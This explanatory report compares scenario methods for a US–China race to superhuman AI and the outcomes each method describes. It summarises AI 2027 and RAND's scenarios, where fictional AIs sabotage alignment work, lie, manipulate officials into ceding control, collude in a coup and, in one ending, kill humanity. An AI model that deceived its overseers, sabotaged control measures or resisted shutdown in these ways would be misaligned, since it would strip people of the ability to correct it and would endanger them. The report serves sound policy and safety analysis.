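# Scenarios for a race to dominant AI: how they are built, what outcomes they describe and how they are compared

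## What is being raced for, and what is a scenario?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most mental work, and their governments increasingly treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Some strategists think the winner could gain lasting control over everyone else. Others expect several rivals to build comparable systems, developers to lose control of their AI, or the technology to change economies without upsetting the balance of power. No past case is similar enough to show who is right. Planners therefore write scenarios, which are consistent accounts of how the competition could unfold, and use them to test their plans.

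### What the competitors want to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. A system could reason as well as any person and still not meet this second definition, because much human work is physical. The reader therefore needs to know which definition a scenario uses. If AGI arrives in a given year, that could mean that most jobs can be automated by then, or only that a laboratory has a very good research assistant.

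Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Amadori and colleagues record a stronger sense of this term too, in which a system surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. A machine that beats any single physicist would help its owner a good deal, but one that could outthink all of a rival's scientists working together would give a much larger advantage. The more dramatic scenarios tend to need something like the second machine.

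An American document about "super intelligence" may now concern an ordinary chatbot. In 2026 President Trump began to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, because he disliked the older name, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry said that it respects Trump's choice of words and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but Chinese texts still use "AI".

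People who expect superhuman AI disagree about what the winner of a race would gain, and Amadori and colleagues sort expert views into three doctrines. Those who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming military and economic power over the rest of the world, and they assume that its operators can keep the system under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine mostly also expect rapid progress, but they think humanity will lose control of the system, whoever builds it, and end up extinct or permanently powerless. The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views in which AI takes over some or nearly all human work, but no army gains a weapon that defeats all the others, and people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

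The doctrines differ mainly on how far AI will upset the military balance and whether its makers can control it. Someone who doubts the military effect sees a commercial race in which coming second is tolerable. Someone who expects the military effect but thinks nobody can control the system sees nothing to gain from winning. Racing almost regardless of the consequences makes sense mainly to people who expect AI to be both militarily decisive and controllable. Amadori and colleagues concede that the boundaries between doctrines are blurred and that many experts hedge between them, so the doctrines probably describe the arguments better than they describe the views of individual experts.

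### Singletons and decisive advantages

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) called the extreme case of dominance a singleton, a term from set theory for a set with one member. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

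The definition covers a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship, and also a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. People living under a singleton might elect those who set its course and still pursue their own aims, much as citizens of a liberal democracy do. A machine in this position could go almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security. Bostrom also counts a moral code as a candidate. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, and enough people follow it and can catch and punish cheats, outsiders do better by joining. The code then spreads to everyone, and if it is demanding enough to steer world society toward common goals, the result is a singleton without a ruler. All these kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. Whether the world would be better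 off with a singleton is a separate question.

By the same logic, a treaty body could be a singleton. Such a body might inspect every large data centre and have the power to shut down any project, American or Chinese, that breaks an agreed limit. Bostrom names the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, but neither comes close to being a singleton, because powerful states could defy both. An AI inspectorate that nobody could defy would meet the definition's requirement of supremacy, but it would control the major features of the world, as the definition also requires, only if power over AI brought power over most other things. A narrow treaty could therefore end the race without creating a singleton in Bostrom's full sense.

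A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase associated with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. In military terms, Amadori and colleagues write, the holder could neutralise its adversaries' defences quickly, using few resources and suffering little or no harm. A state with better drones and faster scientists lacks this advantage while a rival can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The survey's list of relevant technologies therefore includes missile defences that undermine mutual deterrence and cyberattacks that disable a retaliatory force.

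An advantage of this kind is a capacity, whereas a singleton is an arrangement of the world, and either can exist without the other. A power might hold the advantage and leave its rivals alone, or states might form a singleton by agreement without any of them ever having been far ahead. The two ideas are discussed together because Bostrom thought that a decisive technological lead was a plausible route to a singleton, and that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. For those who fear losing the race, that possible permanence distinguishes it from a contest over markets.

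### Who or what would be in charge

Talk of "a single dominant AI" runs together situations that have little in common for the people living under them.

A government may control the leading system and use it to dominate other governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) Amadori and colleagues quote repeatedly, means this when he writes that the free world must prevail. The focus is on which state wins, and the usual contenders are the United States, with or without its allies, and China. This focus can easily leave out domestic politics, but Amadori and colleagues point out that the winning state might not be able to maintain its internal stability.

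A company, or a few people inside one, could hold the system instead. Amadori and colleagues cite an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which the company predicted that those training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. Taken literally, that is a claim about beating other companies. To dominate states as well, a company would have to stop its own government from seizing the model, regulating it or cutting off its electricity. A small group within the company would also have to deal with colleagues who might notice and refuse to cooperate. The plausibility of a corporate or private takeover scenario depends on how it handles these obstacles, which a state that controls its own police and army mostly does not face.

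Another possible outcome is an AI system that no human controls. Amadori and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In one, a single system cooperates until it is strong enough to take over, then does so suddenly. In the other, people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. This may end with a great many systems that humans can no longer overrule, rather than a single dominant one. People who run AI laboratories also worry about losing control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

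These situations can follow one another. For example, a company might build the system, its government might take it over, citing national security, and the government might later lose control of it. An outside observer might see one model far ahead of the rest at every stage. A scenario that ends with "the United States wins" leaves out who gives the system orders and whether it obeys them.

### Scenario, forecast and plan

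A scenario is a possible course of events. A forecast attaches a probability to a course of events, and a plan recommends one.

Aschenbrenner's essays contain a good short example of a scenario. AI research speeds up so sharply that a lead of mere months separates roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and armies without superintelligence are soon hopelessly outclassed. He calls a decisive lead of that length plausible but gives no probability. Amadori and colleagues quote a forecast that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in 2023, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. That interval runs from about 2028 to 2043, and an arrival outside those years would count against the forecast. Aschenbrenner also offers a plan, in which the United States, once it is clearly going to win, should offer China noninterference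 and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in exchange for a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms.

The three need different tests. A planner can learn a lot from a scenario with a one-in-twenty chance of coming true if it exposes a weakness in a policy, so low probability is a poor objection to a scenario. But a plan that needs that scenario to happen will probably fail, even if one can imagine it working.

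In practice writers blur these categories, as the essays just mentioned show. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal relies on forecasts that China's leaders will come to believe they have lost and will then prefer signing to sabotage. His remark that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" sounds like a forecast but can't be scored because it gives no probability. Bostrom judges his singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, more likely true than not. That implies a probability of over one half, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so the absence of a singleton by any given date would not prove him wrong. Readers also mistake vivid scenarios for predictions, particularly when the scenarios include dates.

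### The contest in late 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best known in China. Several of these companies state the goal openly. Amadori and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on turning the company's aim toward superintelligence, and cite Alibaba's chief executive as calling AGI his company's primary objective. Whether the Chinese state has the same goal is disputed. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a study of American perceptions of China by Qian, a scholar at the research institute GovAI, finds that Chinese models are always months behind on benchmarks of general frontier capability. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States comfortably slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Qian's explanation is that people now use "AI race" to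 cover much besides frontier models, including resources and ambitions that contribute little to them. Claims about who is winning are therefore of little use unless they specify what the race is for.

Governments have agreed on little. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on super intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

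The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a line of communication for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds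 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, but press coverage leaves it unclear whether the delegations met that day. Nothing the two governments have announced limits how capable a system either country may build, or how fast.

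## How are scenarios about AI dominance built?

As long as neither government has accepted a limit on what it may build, planners have to prepare for several ways the race could go. Chip shortages, elections, leaks, wars and scientific luck could each change the result, so there are too many possible futures to describe or prepare for them all. Scenario writers therefore simplify, and planners who use their work need to know what the writers left out.

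Three works from 2025 and 2026 simplify the range of possible futures in different ways. One pair of writers asked three yes-or-no questions and described a world for each of the eight combinations of answers. A think tank started with 512 combinations and discarded most of them. A group of forecasters wrote a single story, often month by month, that splits into two endings.

### Three questions and eight worlds

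A driver is an uncertain factor whose value separates one scenario from another. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, chose three drivers for their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026).

They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, which they take to include the ability to improve itself. If it does not reach superintelligence, they expect "bounded and jagged" intelligence, where progress hits limits, at least for a while, and systems that excel at mathematics or coding still struggle with judgement, creativity or some physical work.

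Scenario writers also consider whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough. A rival might steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Copying is hard if the advantage lies in chips, data and expertise that do not come with the model.

The third question is whether China is racing for the frontier or investing in using AI widely, expecting to copy American advances later. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight worlds.

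| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | What Sullivan and Feldman expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Something between an arms race and a space race, in which the winner could gain a lasting advantage |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | The United States stands alone at the frontier and must decide how to use its lead |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Superintelligence spreads quickly, and resilience matters more than containment |
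| Four | Yes | Easy | No | A brief American lead, which others can end soon after they start to race |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | A long, grinding innovation race with lower stakes |
| Six | No | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead, with time to work on safety and accountability |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | A race to spread AI systems around the world, since nobody can keep a breakthrough for long |
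| Eight | No | Easy | No | AI resembles many earlier technologies, and open-source models probably dominate |

The scheme is good at exposing assumptions. China is racing in both World One and World Seven. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls on advanced chips as far as they can be enforced. In World Seven, they expect the controls to bring less benefit and, in extreme cases, to hurt American efforts to spread AI abroad. Two officials who disagree about chip sales may therefore agree about China but have different, unstated assumptions about the technology.

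A yes-or-no answer can hide the reason for it. Rivals might catch up easily because China has built its own supply of advanced chips, in which case American chip controls would achieve almost nothing. They might also catch up through theft or distillation, in which case controls would still delay them somewhat. The table counts both cases as "easy", though Sullivan and Feldman discuss the difference in their text.

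The table also sorts scenarios by their starting conditions rather than their results. In World One, the United States or China could reach superintelligence first, or both could reach it. The two governments might also agree to restrain themselves, although Sullivan and Feldman think such a deal would be fragile. A single row therefore covers most of the outcomes that determine whether the race ends with one power in charge.

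The answers can also change. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing "overnight". World Two might then turn into World One within weeks. American policy can change the answers too, since tighter export controls make catching up harder. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge this and advise readers to think in probabilities along each axis, but doing so loses some of the simplicity that made the table attractive.

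The most serious omission is whether people can control a superintelligence at all. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a danger to manage within several worlds, and suggest that planners could add an axis for beneficial or dangerous superintelligence once superintelligence is clearly within reach. Adherents of the extinction doctrine consider whether people can control it the most important question, and see little difference between Worlds One to Four.

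The choice of drivers also depends on the intended reader. China's strategy is a driver because officials in Washington can choose their own strategy but have to guess China's. A planner in Delhi or Brussels would have to guess both countries' strategies.

### Nine drivers and 512 combinations

Each added yes-or-no driver doubles the number of possible worlds, so four drivers give 16 worlds and nine give 512. Morphological analysis is a way to manage this growth. The writer lists all combinations of driver values, removes the inconsistent ones and works with the rest.

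The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method between August 2024 and April 2025. The team collected 25 factors that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It then kept nine that it judged reasonably independent of one another, not too remote from events, and not merely consequences of other factors on the list.

| Driver | The answer is yes if |
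|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
| Scalable alignment | Someone knows how to give AI its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
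| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least one year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
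| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict AI development above some threshold |

Deciding what goes on such a list takes a lot of judgement. The team dropped public backlash and a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry because they act mainly through other factors, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It also dropped decisive strategic advantage because it judged that superintelligence would probably bring one. That may be right, but it is one of the main points on which people who expect dominance disagree with those who do not. No combination of the nine answers distinguishes a world in which nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence from one in which it fails.

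With the drivers settled, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that do not belong together. This is much faster than judging 512 worlds one at a time, because ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations at once. The Centre for Future Generations printed four exclusion rules:

- No automated AI research and no scalable alignment. The team reasons that alignment is a less critical concern if AI systems never become very capable.
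- A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no safety agreement. The team assumes that these cannot all be true at once.
- Powerful open-weight models and no effective guardrails. The stated aim is to focus on worlds in which people misuse open models.
- Escalating rivalry without automated AI research. Governments would probably not make AI a top security priority, in the team's view, without the rapid gains that automated research brings.

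These rules allow 210 combinations. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight possible combinations, of which the rules allow five. If AI research is automated, the other two can take any value, which gives four. If it is not, alignment has to be "yes" and rivalry "no", which gives one more. The rules also allow seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, narrow lead and agreement, and three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails. No rule restricts useful agents, which can be "yes" or "no". Multiplying these counts gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

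Four rules remove 302 of the 512 worlds, leaving 210. The team then reduced these to about ten archetypes through discussion. It picked out world states it considered essential, such as an escalating contest between the United States and China, and asked whether changing another driver would alter the story enough to matter for a decision. If not, it folded the variation into another scenario. This method is sensible, but an outsider who started from the same 210 worlds could easily end up with a different ten.

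One of the printed rules does not match its explanation. According to the explanation, the team dropped worlds in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. But the rule's code sets guardrails to 0, meaning that they fail, so it removes the misuse worlds that the team wanted to keep. Changing the 0 to a 1 would fix the rule. The total would still be 210 worlds, because either version removes one of the four pairs, but 70 of them would be different. The error seems to be only in the write-up, because one of the published scenarios' endings is the kind of world that the printed code removes. In it, a research group strips the safeguards from an open model and a wave of automated hacking follows.

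Even the corrected rule is not based on consistency. The team says it left out harmless open models because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they were unlikely. This excludes a world close to what many opponents of concentrated power hope for, in which powerful AI is freely available and does no great harm.

The list of drivers defines a narrow lead as less than one year, but the explanation of the narrow-lead rule defines it as at least one year. Under the second definition, the rule would exclude any scenario in which an American company is a year ahead of everyone and no treaty exists, including the best-known front-runner scenario. The first definition makes more sense, because an American company that is a year ahead of all its competitors cannot be less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival.

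The grid has no separate place for a Chinese victory in the race. If a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, it is unclear whether the leading American developer counts as "less than one year ahead". If it does, the rule deletes every world in which China has a clear lead and there is no treaty. If it does not, those worlds get the same code as worlds with a large American lead.

The rule about rivalry doesn't describe a real contradiction either. Governments often spend heavily on a technology because they believe in its future, and that belief can start a race even if it is false. Sullivan and Feldman keep two worlds in which China races although superintelligence never arrives. Their driver differs slightly from automated research, but they evidently think a race without an intelligence explosion is worth planning for. Without this rule, 252 combinations would remain.

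After drafting about ten storylines, the team consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, leaving out people with direct ties to the industry. Their comments changed the scenarios. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was equally worth showing, so the team gave that scenario two endings. The success of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's led the team to give another scenario a new ending, in which development is spread over more countries and companies.

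The Centre for Future Generations published its finished study, *The future of AI*, in July 2025. It describes five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In Big AI, a few companies deploy capable agents and consolidate their control of the market. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development. Arms Race follows two state-backed programmes. In Take-off, AI research speeds itself up until it produces superintelligence.

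The team chose morphological analysis because it can handle more than two dimensions, but the study introduces the scenarios using only two: the speed of progress and whether one developer or many lead the field. Readers who see only those two are unlikely to realize how many decisions went into the scenarios.

The study's team considered giving probabilities but decided that policymakers would learn more from the paths themselves. It did include figures for computing power, with the largest training run growing 2.5-fold a year at first in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The team chose these figures to fit the stories, so they make the scenarios easier to compare but are not evidence that any of them will happen.

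### One story in dated steps

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which five American writers published in the spring of 2025, describes a single course of events in which AI surpasses humans at everything by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the material to make it more engaging.

The AI Futures Project started its scenario from the present. It wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, continuing until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. According to the group's website, about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the decision-makers, and comments from over 100 people also informed the story.

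AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to describe 2025 and 2026. After that, AI in the scenario begins to speed up AI research, so extending past trends no longer helps. The scenario measures this effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

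"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and uses a multiplier for how much AI speeds up the company's algorithmic progress. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and 50 by September. Algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress and additional computing power for the other half. Since only the algorithmic half speeds up, total progress in June runs at about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times its normal rate, which "AI 2027" gives as roughly five. It says the climb through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

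The other part of the method is to work out what each actor would do, given what it knows. In the scenario, China's leaders nationalise their country's AI research in mid-2026 and gather it around a company called DeepCent. Their spies think they can steal an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so the leaders must choose between stealing the current one and waiting for a better one. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but these do little immediate damage because much of China's computing power is by then in one well-defended zone. OpenBrain still pulls ahead, since China has far fewer chips.

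In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and has goals of its own. Researchers find signs, but no proof, that it is sabotaging work meant to keep AI under control. An employee leaks the researchers' memo in October. DeepCent is two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, makes itself indispensable to officials, and persuades the armed forces to hand over more and more work, while China's AI does the same in Beijing. Both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories.

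In 2029 the two competing AIs negotiate a peace and agree to be replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1. The public believes it will serve humanity, but it serves the AIs that designed it. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Neither the United States nor China has won by then. Consensus-1 has no rival and fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, brings in outside researchers and questions isolated copies separately. The copies' lies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, so people can notice if it is plotting, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

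OpenBrain loses its lead because of the pause. To make up for it, the president uses the Defense Production Act of 1950 to close the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a treaty in December 2027 but do not agree on one. By January 2028 OpenBrain has a capable, aligned system. This ending concludes years later with a federal world government and people settling the solar system.

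In this version, humans keep control of the AI through a committee of ten to twenty people. Five to ten are technology executives, and five to ten are government officials, including the president. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare them to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", people able to shape all later generations as they please. As internal checks, all members must approve changes to the AI's rules, and each can read the others' conversations with it, but the public cannot read them.

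The AI Futures Project wrote the two endings of AI 2027 in different ways. It wrote the race ending first, by following the story wherever it seemed to lead. It then wanted a more hopeful ending from the same starting point, and admits that this was harder because it had to steer a difficult situation towards a good result. The race ending is therefore what the writers thought would happen, while the slowdown ending is the most plausible way they could find for humans to stay in charge. Readers who see the two side by side can easily mistake them for equally likely outcomes.

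The fork in AI 2027 also makes the committee's vote look more important than it may be. Humanity survives if two of the ten members change their minds, but several earlier choices made in writing the scenario may matter as much. For example, AI systems in the story stop reasoning in readable text in the spring of 2027. The AI Futures Project notes in an aside that if those systems still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would find it much easier to notice their bad intentions, and the whole story would be more optimistic. The scenario has no branch in which they do.

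The gap between companies is another such choice. OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) is a variant in which two strong American rivals are one month behind, which seemed closer to the real state of the industry at the start of that year. It also departs from the original when Agent-4 is shut down. A company with a one-month lead that pauses for a few months has good reason to fear losing its place to another American company as well as to China.

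### Coverage, detail and the pull of a good story

A planner might reasonably worry about a clear Chinese lead, but none of the three works covers it well. Sullivan and Feldman give it one sentence inside World One, saying that Washington would have to manage and mitigate the harms. The nine-driver grid has no proper way to code it, because the grid's 512 combinations cover only the differences that its drivers define. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent draws level with OpenBrain in the slowdown ending, but it is never a year ahead in either branch.

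A dated story gives more detail than a table. Only a writer who has to explain what happens between October and December 2027 is likely to notice that the leader loses its lead by repairing an unsafe AI, that the president might respond by taking over other companies' computers, and that China might then feel threatened enough to consider war. A row in a table doesn't show these connections, even if its authors have thought of them.

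Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of happening as told (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Readers often feel that detail makes a story more likely, because it makes the story easier to picture.

Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the assumptions that produced it. The eight worlds are easy to trace because a reader who disagrees about China can move to another row, although what happens in each row still depends on judgement. The Centre for Future Generations published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to find mistakes in it, but only the first part of the reduction follows stated rules. *AI 2027* gives many dates and figures, so people can check its forecasts as time passes. It is harder to tell which of its hundreds of assumptions the ending depends on without rewriting the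 story with one of them changed.

A single vivid story also carries the greatest risk of anchoring, which means judging other possibilities by making small adjustments to the first one that came to mind. *AI 2027* had millions of readers, including US Vice President J. D. Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In November 2025 its authors added a note to prevent misunderstandings. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 was the year they had considered most likely at the time of publication, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The title and dated chapters had probably made a stronger impression on readers than the uncertainty behind them.

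They had also warned from the start that they were predicting, not recommending. Their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, shows what they think should happen instead. In that scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

Presenting ten endings without probabilities makes readers less likely to fix on one future, but they may treat all ten as equally probable or remember the most dramatic. A planner who reads several sets of scenarios to avoid anchoring also needs to check how independent they are. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were both in the Centre for Future Generations' expert group. The Centre also usually used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as the upper limit for its own. If both sets contain a rapid take-off driven by automated research, their agreement partly reflects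 the same group's opinion.

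## What outcomes do the published scenarios describe?

Other published sets of scenarios include a Chinese victory, and some consider what a victory by either side would mean for countries outside the race. The widest range comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios, from open rivalry to control by one state or by AI itself.

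### RAND's eight worlds

The RAND team assumes that AGI, which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, is possible and will transform the world. Its eight scenarios combine two factors: whether several actors race closely to build AGI or one leads, and whether the result strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or comes to nothing because development halts.

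The team chose outcomes for their impact rather than their likelihood, and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. It also discusses the assumptions each scenario depends on, so that planners can watch for signs that one is failing.

Two of the worlds end well for the United States. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. AGI helps defenders about as much as attackers, so the military balance holds. The United States and its allies adopt AGI faster than anyone else and jointly deny their rivals chips and data. By the end, the gap between the allies and their rivals is widening.

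In The New '90s, AGI favours attackers, partly because it is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. The US government therefore takes direct control of AGI development. Foreign rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it, and the United States alone decides who gets access.

American allies have very different prospects in these two worlds. In the first, the United States controls only part of the chip supply chain and needs its allies' help to keep chips from China, which gives them bargaining power. In the second, it hardly needs its allies. RAND's grid puts both worlds in the same column because it records gains and losses only for the United States and its adversaries.

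In Cold War 2, the clearest case of open rivalry, AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China reach rough parity, although each tries to deny the other resources. This parity counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States starts out ahead. Both countries deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines while they quarrel over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and each tries to tie other countries to its own AI. The scenario ends with the rivalry unresolved, and a miscalculation could still start a war.

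Authoritarian Advantage comes closer to describing Chinese dominance, though China leads mainly in using AGI. Near-perfect surveillance lets the government find and silence dissidents, and obedient machines replace low-skilled workers. Beijing wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. The United States meanwhile struggles with disinformation, unemployment and unrest, turns protectionist and loses influence abroad. Much of the shift in power comes from American weakness, and China does not win at any single moment.

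This scenario also assumes that AGI will give a dictator the honest advice that human subordinates are often afraid to give. Pavel and colleagues describe such systems as inherently loyal and presumably truthful, but they assume the opposite in the next scenario.

In The AGI Coup, a few companies rush AGI to market and use it to speed up AI research, and armed forces come to depend on it. The safeguards fail. The AGIs cooperate to pursue their own goals, and people who notice the misbehaviour can't switch them off because too much depends on them. A coalition of AGIs becomes the strongest power in the world, and humans live under policies made for the coalition's benefit. The team behind the scenario does not try to explain how such a coup would work, and acknowledges that it would require AI systems to collude on a larger scale than researchers have observed so far.

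In the Wild Frontier scenario, AGI spreads widely and weakens governments. Chips become easy to obtain, powerful models leak or are free to download, and AGI is cheap to build. Companies, criminals and political radicals gain abilities that only states used to have, and reckless developers release dangerous systems. Governments exhaust their resources on one emergency after another, and nobody ends up in charge.

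RAND classifies the last two scenarios as "halted". In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident, such as one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China both sign but continue development in breach of the treaty, though more slowly, and end up watching each other for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or economic growth. No scenario in the set includes a treaty that its signatories keep. The Corked Bottle does not fit RAND's "halted" category, which covers worlds where AGI never arrives and so has no effect on geopolitics.

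In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China is short of advanced chips and fears falling behind for good, so it considers using force, perhaps over Taiwan, before the gap widens. The RAND team compares China's position with Japan's before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but notes that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. The scenario ends when the conflict could escalate out of control. AI development halts only if seizing or destroying a few key sites is enough to cripple a rival's programme, and the team admits that it may not be.

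Pavel and colleagues conclude that centralisation is perhaps the most important factor in how AGI changes geopolitics. The grid cannot show this, because each of its four results occurs once with several developers and once with a single leader. In the stories, centralisation mostly changes the margin of victory, turning a lead shared with allies into sole leadership and parity with China into Chinese predominance.

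RAND's thinking also changed considerably in under two years. In *AI and Geopolitics* (2023), Pavel, Ke and colleagues sorted possible futures by who controls AI: American companies, the American government, China after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments, companies and universities. They argued that AI had no obvious inputs for governments to control, since data and computing power were widely available. In the 2025 scenarios, control of chips is one of the main ways to influence how many actors can build AGI.

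### Three endings to an unchecked race

RAND's team looked for the outcomes that would matter most. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens tried to deduce where a race leads from a few assumptions about the technology and about how states behave. Two of them, Amadori and Behrens, also worked on the survey of the three doctrines. The argument of their paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), has five steps:

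1. No international agreement prevents anyone from developing dangerous AI.
2. AI takes over the work that limits the pace of AI research. From then on, a single factor drives all of a country's strategically important abilities: how good its best AI is at improving AI.
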